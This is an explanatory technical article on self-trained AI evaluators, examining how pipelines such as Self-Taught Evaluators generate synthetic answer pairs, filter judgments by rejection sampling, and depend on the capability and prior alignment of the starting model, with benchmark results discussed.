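# How the starting model limits self-trained AI evaluators

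## What a self-trained evaluator is and what it starts from

A self-trained evaluator is a large language model that has learned to judge other models' answers from examples written by a model rather than a person. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers constantly need to know which of two answers is better, and they have usually taught models to judge this by paying people for thousands of comparisons. For a self-trained evaluator, a model instead writes pairs of answers, one of them meant to be worse, and a model also writes the judgments from which the evaluator learns. How well this works may depend a good deal on how capable the starting models are and whether earlier training has already fitted them to what people prefer.

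### Why models judge models

Many chatbot answers cannot be marked simply right or wrong. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot determine which of two cover letters is better. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, and their scores match human opinion poorly on complex or creative tasks, as Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira note in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). Human evaluators do better but are scarce and expensive. So developers give a language model the question, the answers and some criteria and ask it to judge the answers, a method called LLM-as-a-judge.

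The verdicts are mainly used to steer a model during training towards the better-rated of its own answers, and to rank finished models. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, relies on judges of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored all 1,000 tasks for every model under test. The Gemini judge passed 65.4% of attempts on average and the GPT judge 62.3%. Although these averages are close, Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge.

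Model judges also have consistent biases. Silva and colleagues list biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and a model's own output. These biases do more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because the model being trained learns to produce the kinds of answers they favour.

### Verdicts, reasons and scores

The most common task for a judge is the pairwise verdict. The judge receives an instruction, two answers labelled A and B, and a prompt that sets out the criteria, then names the better answer. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), from Meta's FAIR laboratory, gave self-trained evaluators their best-known form. Its judge writes a short explanation before giving the letter. In one sample judgment, a user has asked for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and both answers reach 35% by the same formula. The judge gives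 both full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula, then prefers A on "contextual understanding" because A used the phrase "percentage difference". It could as easily have preferred B, which opens by calling the change an increase. The format doesn't allow ties, so the judge had to find some reason to prefer one answer.

The order of the answers also affects an evaluator's judgment. On a standard test, one of their trained evaluators was right 85.5% of the time when the better answer always came first and 91.1% when it always came second. The usual remedy is to ask the evaluator twice, swapping the answers the second time. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of judges on legal questions, averages the two results, while Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, accept a preference only if it is the same both times.

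The older alternative is a reward model that outputs a bare number. To build one, developers take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that produces a single score, and train it on preference pairs. The standard recipe, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues set out in *RewardBench 2* (2025), assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on their scores r(A) and r(B):

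P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Training minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which pushes the score of each chosen answer above that of its rejected partner. Only the gap between scores is meaningful, so a developer can't interpret a score of 4 on its own.

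A judge that writes out its reasoning takes more compute to run than a reward model, because it produces a paragraph or a page instead of one number. But people can read its reasons, and developers can change its criteria by editing the prompt. Its judgments are also text, so another model can be trained on them directly, which makes this form of self-training possible.

However, the reasons a judge gives may not be what its verdict is based on. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge with a reward only for the right final verdict. Its verdicts improved from 72.8% to 74.9% correct, but its judgments on the separate criteria meant to support those verdicts got worse, falling from 58.6% to 54.3% when measured against references that another model had drawn from human feedback. Wang and colleagues likewise check only the verdict when they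 choose which judgments to train on, so their filter does not remove bad arguments for the right answer.

A more accurate judge does not always train a better model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared creative-writing judges that reason first with ones that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size. But when each kind was used to train a story-writing model, the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, and a third trained model rated the stories, so the result does not show that reasoning caused the difference. It is still a good reason not to treat a judge's benchmark score as a measure of its usefulness in training.

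### What a model has been through before it judges

Almost every model used as a judge has gone through several training stages, and each stage contributes something a judge needs.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. In doing so it learns language, facts and a good deal of reasoning skill, but it doesn't reliably learn to answer questions. After pretraining alone, a model given a question may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

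Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, which teaches it to follow instructions. This allows a judge to read a page of criteria, apply them to two answers and give a verdict in the required form.

Preference alignment adds training on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices, then train the language model to earn high scores from it, which is why Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024) describes reward models as an important part of aligning pretrained models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods teach the model a standard for what makes an answer better, such as how much detail to give, what tone to take, and when to refuse. A judge seems likely to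 use the same standard when it compares two correct answers.

The research institute Ai2 released a version of its open Tulu 3 models from each of the later training stages, and these versions give an idea of how much each stage adds. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested them. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit constraints such as a word limit, Tulu 3 scored 72.3 after instruction tuning, 81.0 after DPO, a form of preference training, and 82.6 in its final form, after further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On AdvancedIF, a harder test, the scores were 17.0, 23.9 and 25.0. So preference training improved the model's ability to follow instructions, not just its tone. But these tests measure how well a model answers, and its ability to judge may not improve by the same amount.

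Meta trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on human preferences as well as instructions, although the word "Instruct" in its name suggests only instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues started from this model, so their description of an evaluator trained without human preference labels is accurate for their own training loop but not for the model's earlier training.

### Three roles that one model or several can fill

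Someone has to decide which models to put where, and there are three places to fill.

| Role | What it supplies | Main run of *Self-Taught Evaluators* |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the responses | The pairs of answers, and with them the label saying which is better | Mixtral 8x22B Instruct |
| First judge | The reasoning and verdicts that the evaluator first learns to imitate | Mixtral 8x22B Instruct |
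| Starting weights | The model whose parameters the training changes | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |

The roles can fail separately. A poor writer produces pairs in which the supposedly worse answer is fine, so the label is wrong. A poor first judge can reach the right verdict through reasoning that is unfit for training. A model with weak starting weights may fail to learn from good training data.

Published accounts often don't distinguish the model that writes the first responses and judgments from the model being trained, mainly because of how they use the word "seed". In Wang and colleagues' work, Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, wrote the answers and the first set of judgments, and the Llama evaluator took over the judging only from the next round on. But they call Llama-3-70B-Instruct their seed, which would naturally lead a reader to think that Llama taught itself from the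 first step. It is clearer to use "seed model" for whatever writes the first responses and judgments, and "starting weights" for the model under training.

Chen and colleagues split the roles further when they built their judge STEP-GRM. They took the pairs of answers and the preference labels from existing datasets, had Qwen3.5-397B-A17B write the example evaluations, and trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on them. This is not self-training, because the preference labels came with the data, but it shows that the model that writes the example evaluations can be fifty or a hundred times the size of the model trained on them.

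### Why builders want to avoid human labels

One reason to train an evaluator on generated data instead of human labels is cost. Comparing two proofs or two pieces of code takes an expert, which makes the labels expensive. Wang and colleagues add that labels become outdated. Each label records a choice between two answers from the models available at the time. As models improve, their mistakes become rarer and harder to spot, so a judge trained on older models' mistakes has seen few examples like the ones it now has to catch. Cost and aging are both less of a problem with a generated dataset, because its builder can produce it again with newer models.

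Wang and colleagues still used human-written instructions, which they drew from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They removed the human decision about which answer is better.

Some evidence suggests that this decision is worth paying for. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with a score-giving reward model and added preference pairs filtered in different ways. Filtering by language models alone raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. But in a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added just 0.4 points to a starting score of 71.0, while annotators who also had written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants added 3.2. The human labels that helped most were therefore the expensive kind that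 builders hope to avoid.

Liu and colleagues asked models to sort existing pairs of responses whose right answer was unknown, so their study doesn't test self-training directly. In a self-trained pipeline, the right answer is supposed to be known because one response in each pair was made bad on purpose.

### The two benchmarks

Most claims about evaluators rest on RewardBench, which Ai2 launched in March 2024. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the judge has to pick the chosen one, so guessing gives 50%. The items fall into four groups (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning), and *RewardBench* favours pairs with a subtle but verifiable difference, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Published scores reach 97.8, from an experimental 8-billion-parameter reward model by Liu and colleagues. They also warn that the test is close to saturated and that a rise from about 80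 to above 90 often brings no gain on other benchmarks. Most of the headline improvement in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, from 75.4 to 88.3, is in that range.

RewardBench 2 followed in 2025, with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%. Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The experimental model by Liu and colleagues scores 86.5. Jia and colleagues report 90.7 with Qwen3-235B, a general model that they gave carefully refined written criteria but did not train as a judge. They compared answers in pairs, so their figure may not be directly comparable with results from the one-in-four format.

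### The condition that Wang and colleagues attached

The success of an untrained Qwen model as a judge makes it unclear how much of any self-trained evaluator's skill was there before training. Wang and colleagues partly address this in the limitations section of their paper. They explain that their method relies on a model to produce the first preferences, so it assumes that this model can already evaluate sensibly. They say it needs "a capable instruction fine-tuned model which is already reasonably aligned" with human, legal or policy preferences. They used models of 70 billion parameters and did not study whether the method works on smaller ones.

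That condition combines two requirements, capability and alignment, and a model can meet one without the other. It is also unclear which model the condition applies to, because Mixtral produced the first preferences in the main run, but the paper calls Llama the seed. The condition is also an assumption, since every evaluator in the paper started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which was both large and preference-aligned. The experiments therefore could not show what happens when the starting model is neither.

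## How an evaluator is trained on generated judgments

Wang and colleagues introduced the procedure that later self-trained evaluators build on. The evaluator learns only from judgments that picked the intended winner of a pair.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced this way of filtering in *STaR*. They had a language model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, trained the original model on it, and repeated the cycle. This method requires an answer key, which open-ended questions lack, but Wang and colleagues found a way to create one.

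### Choosing the instructions

The pipeline starts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct sorted the instructions into fifteen categories, such as coding, creative writing and summarization. Wang and colleagues kept 20,582 instructions from the reasoning category because they expected these to be hard. The selected instructions involve logic and science more often than those in WildChat as a whole, and relationships and entertainment less often.

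One round of training on the reasoning instructions raised the evaluator's RewardBench score from 75.4 to 83.5. Training on coding instructions from WildChat raised it to 79.4, and training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised it to 79.3. Most of the difference came from the Chat Hard category, which consists largely of trick questions and answers that subtly miss the instruction. The reasoning instructions raised the score in that category from 58.9 to 70.6, while the coding instructions lowered it to 55.9.

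### Writing a worse answer on purpose

Mixtral next answered each instruction normally, and this became the better answer. To get the worse one, Wang and colleagues showed Mixtral the instruction and its answer, and asked for a modified instruction that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original. They also asked Mixtral to write a good answer to the modified instruction in the same reply. If a user had asked how vaccines work, the modified instruction might be to explain how companies make them. The second answer would be fluent, accurate and closely related, but it would not answer the user's question.

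The pipeline then treats the first answer as the winner. This is a pseudo-label because it comes from how Mixtral wrote the pair, and nobody checks it.

Wang and colleagues also tried the simpler method of asking a model for a bad answer to the original instruction, which got a RewardBench score of 80.7, against 83.8 with modified instructions. An earlier project by Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), described in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, may explain the difference. While building a test for judges called LLMBar, they asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful or incorrect. Most of what GPT-4 wrote was either correct or obviously wrong. A judge can't learn much from pairs with obvious mistakes, and it learns the wrong thing when the "bad" answer is fine.

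Zeng and colleagues also used modified instructions for part of their test, and had two problems that matter for training. The first was that ChatGPT failed in almost all cases to write the modified instructions, so they used GPT-4. Changing a question just enough to spoil the answer is evidently hard, and a weak model may not be able to do it. The second problem was that when the two instructions were too similar, the answer to one could be correct for the other. They checked the pairs by hand and corrected or removed the ones where this had happened. Wang and colleagues have no such step and rely on the judge to deal with bad pairs.

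### Fifteen attempts at one verdict

The pipeline puts the two answers in random order and asks a judge for 15 judgments. The judge samples with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so the judgments can differ. The judge is Mixtral in the first round and the previous round's Llama evaluator in each later round.

The pipeline then removes every judgment whose verdict doesn't match the label and picks one of the rest at random. If none of the 15 match, it drops the example. Drawing several outputs and keeping only those that pass a test is called rejection sampling.

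It is easy to work out how strict this test is. Suppose that each verdict has a chance p of matching the label, independently of the others. All 15 verdicts miss with probability (1 − p)^15, so

chance of keeping the example = 1 − (1 − p)^15

| Chance that one verdict matches the label | Share of examples kept |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 2% | 26% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 99.997% |

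The filter does almost nothing to screen out a judge that is guessing. A judge that decided by coin toss would lose, on average, fewer than one of the 20,582 examples, and even one that was right only 2% of the time would keep about a quarter of them.

Real judges are more confident about some pairs than others, so p varies from pair to pair. The filter removes pairs on which the judge almost always disagrees with the label, because either the judge or the label is wrong. Even a good judge doesn't reliably remove the wrong labels. Suppose a label favors the worse answer, and the judge recognizes this in 90% of its attempts. The judge still agrees with the label in the other 10%, which is enough to keep 79% of such pairs. Each of these enters the training data with an argument for the worse answer.

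The filter ensures that every verdict in the training data matches its label. If the labels are sound, the verdicts are correct even when the judge is guessing, and the evaluator can learn something from them alone. But when a guess is correct by chance, the filter also keeps the explanation the judge wrote before it, even if the explanation is poor.

Zelikman and colleagues had warned that tasks with a high chance of guessing right, such as binary decisions, "yield many poor rationales", and they called filtering out the bad reasoning an open problem. When they drew more samples at higher temperatures, including 0.7, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. Both warnings apply to Wang and colleagues' pipeline, because their task is a binary decision and they draw 15 samples at 0.7.

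The pipeline still worked, most likely because its judges were already competent. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. Mixtral and Llama-3-70B-Instruct are much larger and had been trained to follow instructions, so their judgments on most pairs were probably not random guesses. If so, the filter would not have made the pipeline work with a poor judge.

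The size of the training set is therefore a poor measure of how good the judge is. Wang and colleagues expect the set to grow as the evaluator improves, because a better judge finds a correct verdict for more pairs. But a judge that matches the label only 20% of the time already keeps 96% of the pairs. The share of all sampled verdicts that match their labels, counted before the filter, is more informative. It is 50% for a guessing judge and should be well above that for a competent one, provided that the labels are mostly right.

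The pipeline does catch one kind of bad judge, one that always gives the same verdict. Before training, Wang and colleagues select equal numbers of examples with A and B as the winner. A judge that always chose A would leave only pairs in which A was the labelled winner, with no B examples to balance them.

A stricter filter could keep an example only when at least 12 of the 15 verdicts matched the label. A coin-tossing judge would then keep under 2% of its examples, while a judge that was right 90% of the time would keep about 94%. But this filter would also discard the pairs that the judge usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right, and those may be the ones it can learn most from. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a judge of image descriptions and other answers about pictures. They instead keep a pair only if the judge is right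 with the answers in both orders. With one judgment per order, a guessing judge would pass a quarter of the time.

### A label with no difference behind it

Wang and colleagues illustrate their training data with a judgment about the numbers 16,200 and 12,000, in which the judge preferred response A because it used the phrase "percentage difference". The pair of responses behind that judgment shows how a label can carry no information.

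The two answers differ only in their term for the 35%, which is "percentage difference" in A and "percentage increase" in B. The paper does not include the modified instruction, but it presumably replaced "percentage difference" with "percentage increase". That change would leave the answer the same.

So B is also a good answer to the original question, and the label favouring A reflects only the order in which Mixtral wrote the two answers. Zeng and colleagues found the same failure and removed it by hand.

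The filter works least well on pairs like this, where the two answers are equally good. A fair judge that has to choose between them will pick each about half the time, so p is about 50% and the example will almost certainly pass the filter. The evaluator then trains on the judge's trivial reason for choosing A as an example of good judging.

A few examples like this would do little harm among thousands of sound ones, but Wang and colleagues do not report how common they are. A developer could estimate this by having people read a hundred or so random pairs before training. That would bring some human checking back into the process, but far less than labelling the whole set would require.

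### Keeping bad reasoning out

There is some evidence that the quality of an evaluator's explanations is connected to the quality of its verdicts, which makes bad explanations more of a concern. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) broke human experts' explanations into separate points and counted how many also appeared in a judge's explanation. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the answer that the experts preferred. o3's explanation included the facts that the other answer broke the limit and never named the game. o3-mini's explanation cited the chosen answer's emoji and clear labels as strengths, and contained none of the experts' four points.

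The same researchers then trained judges by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They rewarded some judges for any correct verdict and others only when their reasons also matched the experts'. Rewarding reasons also improved the verdicts, by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench, both difficult benchmarks. This suggests that weak explanations in the training data can make an evaluator less accurate, although the experiment used reinforcement learning rather than the filtered fine-tuning of *Self-Taught Evaluators*.

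However, this method needs explanations written by people, which brings back the cost of human labels. *R-Align* (2026) has a second model check the explanation and gives a reward only if both the verdict and the explanation pass. But such a checker needs a standard to compare the explanation with, and it can make mistakes.

Two later projects from Meta kept the generated pairs and changed what the judge learns from them. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) reused the WildChat answers that Mixtral had written. Their judge writes an evaluation plan for the instruction, then carries it out. They trained it with DPO, using judgments that reached the right verdict as preferred examples and those that reached the wrong one as rejected examples. The judge scored 93.9 on RewardBench.

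*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge on pairs made in the same way and on pairs of right and wrong solutions to math problems. The judge earns one of the rewards only if it chooses correctly with the two answers in both orders. Training raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on RewardBench from 85.4 to 93.3.

Both methods handle guessing better than the original filter, which trains the evaluator only on the lucky guesses. They also count failed judgments against the model, so an argument that leads to the right verdict only half the time is discouraged about as much as it is encouraged. However, neither method checks the argument itself. Both also started from newer Llama models than Wang and colleagues used, so their higher scores do not show how much the change in training contributed.

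### Training the evaluator, and starting again

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning. The model reads the instruction and both answers, and learns to reproduce the judgment that the filter kept. It is trained only to predict the text of the judgment, so it does not learn to write the answers. Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 100 steps and chose between the copies by measuring accuracy and sensitivity to answer order on held-out pairs.

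In the first round, then, Llama-3-70B-Instruct learned to imitate Mixtral. This is usually called distillation, and it is not yet self-training.

The headline run therefore began with outside supervision. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes the method as replacing that supervision with the judge's own judgments, but this is accurate only from the second round on. It is also unclear whether Llama ever wrote any of the answers. Wang and colleagues say that Mixtral wrote them and that the pairs were built once, before the first round, but also that each round uses the previous model to generate preferences. If the pairs stayed the same, every round used Mixtral's labels.

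Lin and colleagues used a single model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, for every step. It wrote the answers, inserted errors into some of them, judged the pairs and trained on its own judgments. Its score on VL-RewardBench, a test of models that judge answers about images, rose from 38% to 54%.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* starts every training round from the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct weights. Zelikman and colleagues also restart from their original model each round, to avoid overfitting. Lin and colleagues instead continue training the previous round's evaluator, so changes to the weights build up.

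Each round restarts from Llama's original weights, so a round can influence the next one only through the judgments it produces. A flaw in an early evaluator's judgments can still spread, because the next evaluator is trained on its explanations. But the final evaluator is only one fine-tuning run away from those weights, so more rounds do not take it further from Llama's existing knowledge and preferences in the way that continued training might.

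### What the evaluator scored

After five rounds, the evaluator scored 88.3 on RewardBench, up from 75.4 for the untrained model. The same Llama model reached 85.6 when Wang and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations.

| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
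| After training on generated data | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| After training on HelpSteer2 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

The improvement is 12.3 points, not 12.9, because the starting score and the scores after training average different test sets. The starting score of 75.4, taken from *RewardBench*, includes a fifth group of older test sets at half weight. The two scores after training are plain averages of the four categories in the table. By that method, the untrained model scores about 76.

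Generated data did about as well as HelpSteer2's human labels, which is impressive for data that needed no annotators, but it did not clearly do better. The HelpSteer2 score comes from a single round, and further rounds on the same labels raised it to 87.0. A score-giving reward model that Nvidia trained from Llama 3 70B on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8.

The evaluator's whole lead over the HelpSteer2 version, which scores 85.6, comes from Chat Hard, where it is 14 points ahead. Across the other three categories it averages 89.7, compared with 90.8 for the HelpSteer2 version. Chat Hard also resembles the evaluator's training data. Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 226 come from parts of LLMBar where the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction. Mixtral wrote the worse answers in the training data the same way, so the evaluator was trained on the kind of mistake that about half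 of this category tests.

That can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues' evaluator scored lower on Chat Hard when they trained it on coding instructions from WildChat. But it does mean the overall score probably overstates how much better the evaluator became at judging in general. Its agreement with people on another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose by only about one point.

The rise in Safety, from 69.2 to 91.5, is harder to attribute to the training data. This category tests whether a judge prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and a helpful answer when a request only sounds dangerous. The training instructions were about reasoning, and even the GSM8K mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with refusals, raised the Safety score to 79.4 in a single round. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had probably already learned when a refusal is appropriate from its earlier preference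 training, and practice at judging helped it apply this. If so, a good part of the improvement depended on the starting model's existing alignment.

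## Choosing the model that writes the first data

Building an evaluator requires a model to write the pairs of answers and a model to write the first judgments of them. The simplest option is to use the model that will become the evaluator for both. Wang and colleagues instead used Mixtral and trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on what it wrote. They also tried Llama as the writer in a small experiment, which is the most direct evidence on how much the choice matters.

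### Mixtral's data against Llama's

The experiment trained the same Llama weights for one round on three sets of data, then scored each evaluator on RewardBench.

| Wrote the answers | Wrote the judgments | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Mixtral | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Llama | Llama | 81.4 | 97.2 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 77.5 |
| Mixtral | Llama | 80.0 | 97.5 | 70.0 | 72.8 | 79.4 |

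The comparison leaves out the fourth combination, Mixtral judging Llama's answers. Mixtral judging its own answers scored highest overall, but most of its lead over the lowest-scoring combination, Llama judging Mixtral's answers, comes from the Safety category. Llama judging Mixtral's answers scored 72.8 on Safety, at least 12 points below the other two combinations. Averaged over the other three categories, Mixtral judging its own answers scored 83.3, Llama judging Mixtral's answers scored 82.3, and Llama judging its own answers scored 80.2.

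The cause of that low Safety score is unclear. Neither Mixtral's answers nor Llama's judging explains it alone, because the score was 85.7 when Mixtral judged its own answers and 85.0 when Llama judged its own. Combining the two might have lowered the score, but an unlucky training run seems at least as likely. From the second round on, the main run apparently used almost the same combination, with a once-trained Llama judging Mixtral's answers, and its Safety score rose to 89.5.

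Each row is a single run, and other results from Wang and colleagues suggest how much single runs vary. They mixed generated data with HelpSteer2's human labels, and as the human share rose from zero to 100%, the RewardBench scores were 83.5, 85.8, 83.3, 84.2, 85.8, 84.7 and 85.6. There is no obvious reason why five parts generated data to one part human should score 2.5 points higher than two parts to one, so most of this variation is presumably noise. The gap between Mixtral's data and Llama's is also 2.5 points, so it could be noise too.

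According to the paper, the generated data in the mixing experiment came from Llama. Used alone, that data gave the first score in the series, 83.5, but Llama's data gave 81.4 in the table above. If both descriptions are right, two runs on Llama's data differ by 2.1 points, and the better one is only 0.4 points behind Mixtral.

Chat Hard has 456 pairs, so a score near 69 has a margin of error of about four points either way, which covers all three scores in that column. The order of the answers matters less. The finished evaluator scored between 88.3 and 88.9 over five random orderings.

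The comparison doesn't establish that Mixtral writes better data than Llama. Llama's own data raised its score by more than five points, to 81.4, which suggests that the method can start without a second model. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct are both large and instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method works when a weak model writes the data. Anyone choosing between two models of similar strength would need several runs of each to see a difference of this size, and may do better to pick the more convenient one.

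### A first judge that has learned from human labels

To give the pipeline a better first judge, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on HelpSteer2 and had it write the judgments for the generated pairs. The resulting evaluator scored 87.0 after one round, 3.1 points more than with Mixtral as the first judge. Its Reasoning score was 85.8, close to the 86.7 that Llama reached when trained on HelpSteer2 directly, so the evaluator seems to have learned some of what the human labels taught the first judge.

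The advantage did not last. A second round gave 86.6, with the Chat score falling from 95.8 to 92.2. The label-free run scored 86.0 after its second round, passed 87.0 in its third and reached 88.3 in its fifth. The human labels therefore saved about two rounds of training. A team that already has ten thousand labels might as well use them this way, but this result gives little reason to buy them.

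### One small model in every role

Lin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested the opposite arrangement on judges for questions about images. One model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, filled every role. Because it has only 11 billion parameters, the study is also a better test of what a small model can do when it writes its own data. The project took about 400 GPU hours. The researchers estimate that buying the judgments from GPT-4 would have cost $5,000 to $10,000.

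They started with 100,000 questions about images and made pairs in two ways, depending on the kind of answer.

For captions and other long answers, the model wrote two versions, then changed one or two details in one of them while keeping its length, structure and style. In one example, the original describes a busy downtown with glass skyscrapers of 40 to 50 stories, and the altered version describes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 stories. Some prompts required the change to come near the beginning, the middle or the end, presumably so that the judge couldn't learn to look in only one place.

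The unaltered description is labeled as the better one, although nobody checks that it is accurate and an 11-billion-parameter model makes many mistakes about images. Because the two descriptions begin as separate drafts, a good draft with one detail changed could still be better than a poor draft left alone, in which case the label is wrong.

Changing a detail doesn't work for short answers, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, because the result is often obviously wrong. Instead, the model answered each of these questions 16 times. Its most common answer became the better one if at least five of the 16 agreed, and a random different answer became the worse one. Lin and colleagues call this majority voting, although the most common answer didn't need a majority. A threshold of three gave similar final scores but needed more data, and a threshold of eight left too few examples.

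The judge then had to prefer the intended winner regardless of which response came first. Only 19% of the data passed at the start, less than the 25% expected from guessing, so the untrained model probably strongly favored one position. By the fourth round, 43% passed.

On VL-RewardBench, the evaluator's score rose from 38.3% to 53.8% (the paper's abstract gives the final figure as 51%). Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the untrained model must have favoured the worse answers or often failed to give a usable verdict. The trained model was only slightly better than guessing. The test is hard, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.6% and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model 53.9%.

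The evaluator compares much less favorably with larger models on a second test, Multimodal RewardBench. Its score rose from 49.9% to 53.9%, while the larger Llama scored 61.8% and Claude 72.1%. A small model can evidently write data that corrects some of its own faults as a judge, but it is much less certain that this makes it a good judge.

### Why the most common answer beat the correct one

The short-answer questions came with correct answers, so Lin and colleagues could also build pairs from the correct answers and compare the two kinds of pairs. Although they expected some of the majority answers to be wrong, the majority pairs gave better evaluators, by 8.6% on average in the reasoning part of VL-RewardBench and 9.5% in the part of Multimodal RewardBench that asks short questions about images.

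This is partly because the judge accepted more of the majority pairs, which gave each round more training data. Cutting the majority set to the size of the other one shrank its lead but did not eliminate it. The difference in acceptance makes sense because the same model wrote and judged the answers, so it will tend to agree with the answer it usually gives. If the model rarely reaches the correct answer, the judge will often reject that answer, and the pair drops out of the training data.

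Their other explanation is that a judge can reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. In one pair, two answers copy a number from an image and one of them adds a digit. The judge picked the accurate copy, but only because that answer also described the font and where the text was. This explanation is weak because the majority version also checks only the verdict and would have kept the same judgment. The researchers concede they can't show that majority labels lead to sounder reasoning.

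The difficulty of the questions may explain more. When at least five attempts agree, the model usually understands the question at least partly, and its argument for that answer is likely to have some substance. When a correct answer appears only once in 16 attempts, the judge has to defend an answer it could not reliably work out, which makes the pair harder to learn from even though it is more accurate.

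The writing model's most common answer can therefore be a more useful label than the correct answer, as long as the model is usually right. On questions the model consistently gets wrong, this label trains the evaluator to prefer the wrong answer. The method is reasonable for subjects the model already handles well, but it is a bad way to extend the model to new ones.

### The errors a writer can produce

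The gains that Lin and colleagues found largely match the kinds of error in their training data. Their pipeline inserted false details into image descriptions, and the judge's accuracy on hallucinations (claims about things not in the image) rose from 30.4% to 51.4%. The pipeline also paired common short answers with alternatives, and accuracy on short questions about images rose from 56.5% to 68.9%. Accuracy on safety rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%. The researchers attribute this to never having asked the model for biased or toxic answers, so the judge had no examples of how those differ from acceptable ones.

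If a pipeline's worse answers all come from the model that writes its data, the evaluator can learn from the answer pairs only the differences that model puts into them. If the model never writes a subtle legal error or a cruel joke, for example, the pairs won't train the evaluator to spot one.

But the missing examples can't fully explain the safety results. Wang and colleagues didn't ask for harmful answers either, and their Safety score rose by more than 20 points. One round of training on harmlessness data, in which people had chosen between two answers, gave a Safety score of 87.0, while one round on coding questions gave 85.3. Safety examples made little difference for their 70-billion-parameter Llama, most likely because it could already tell safe answers from harmful ones. The 11-billion-parameter model may have started with much less of this ability, and the two safety tests also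 differ. So the limits of the model that writes the data matter most for distinctions the starting model can't already make.

The judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained show a similar pattern. In the training pairs, the worse answer either responds to a different instruction or gets a math problem wrong, so the pairs contain little information about which of two adequate answers people would like more. Whitehouse and colleagues tested their 70-billion-parameter judge on Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark with separate parts for correctness and for human taste. Training raised the judge's accuracy at picking correct answers from 65.7% to 72.9%, and on math from 73.1% to 86.0%, but its agreement with people's choices between chatbot answers rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%.

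Other results are more favorable to generated pairs. The smaller judge by Whitehouse and colleagues gained almost four points on the same human choices, starting from a lower score. The evaluator by Wang and colleagues improved from 65.5% to 71.0% on human ratings held out from HelpSteer2. People often prefer correct and relevant responses, so an evaluator that gets better at judging correctness and relevance will often agree with people more.

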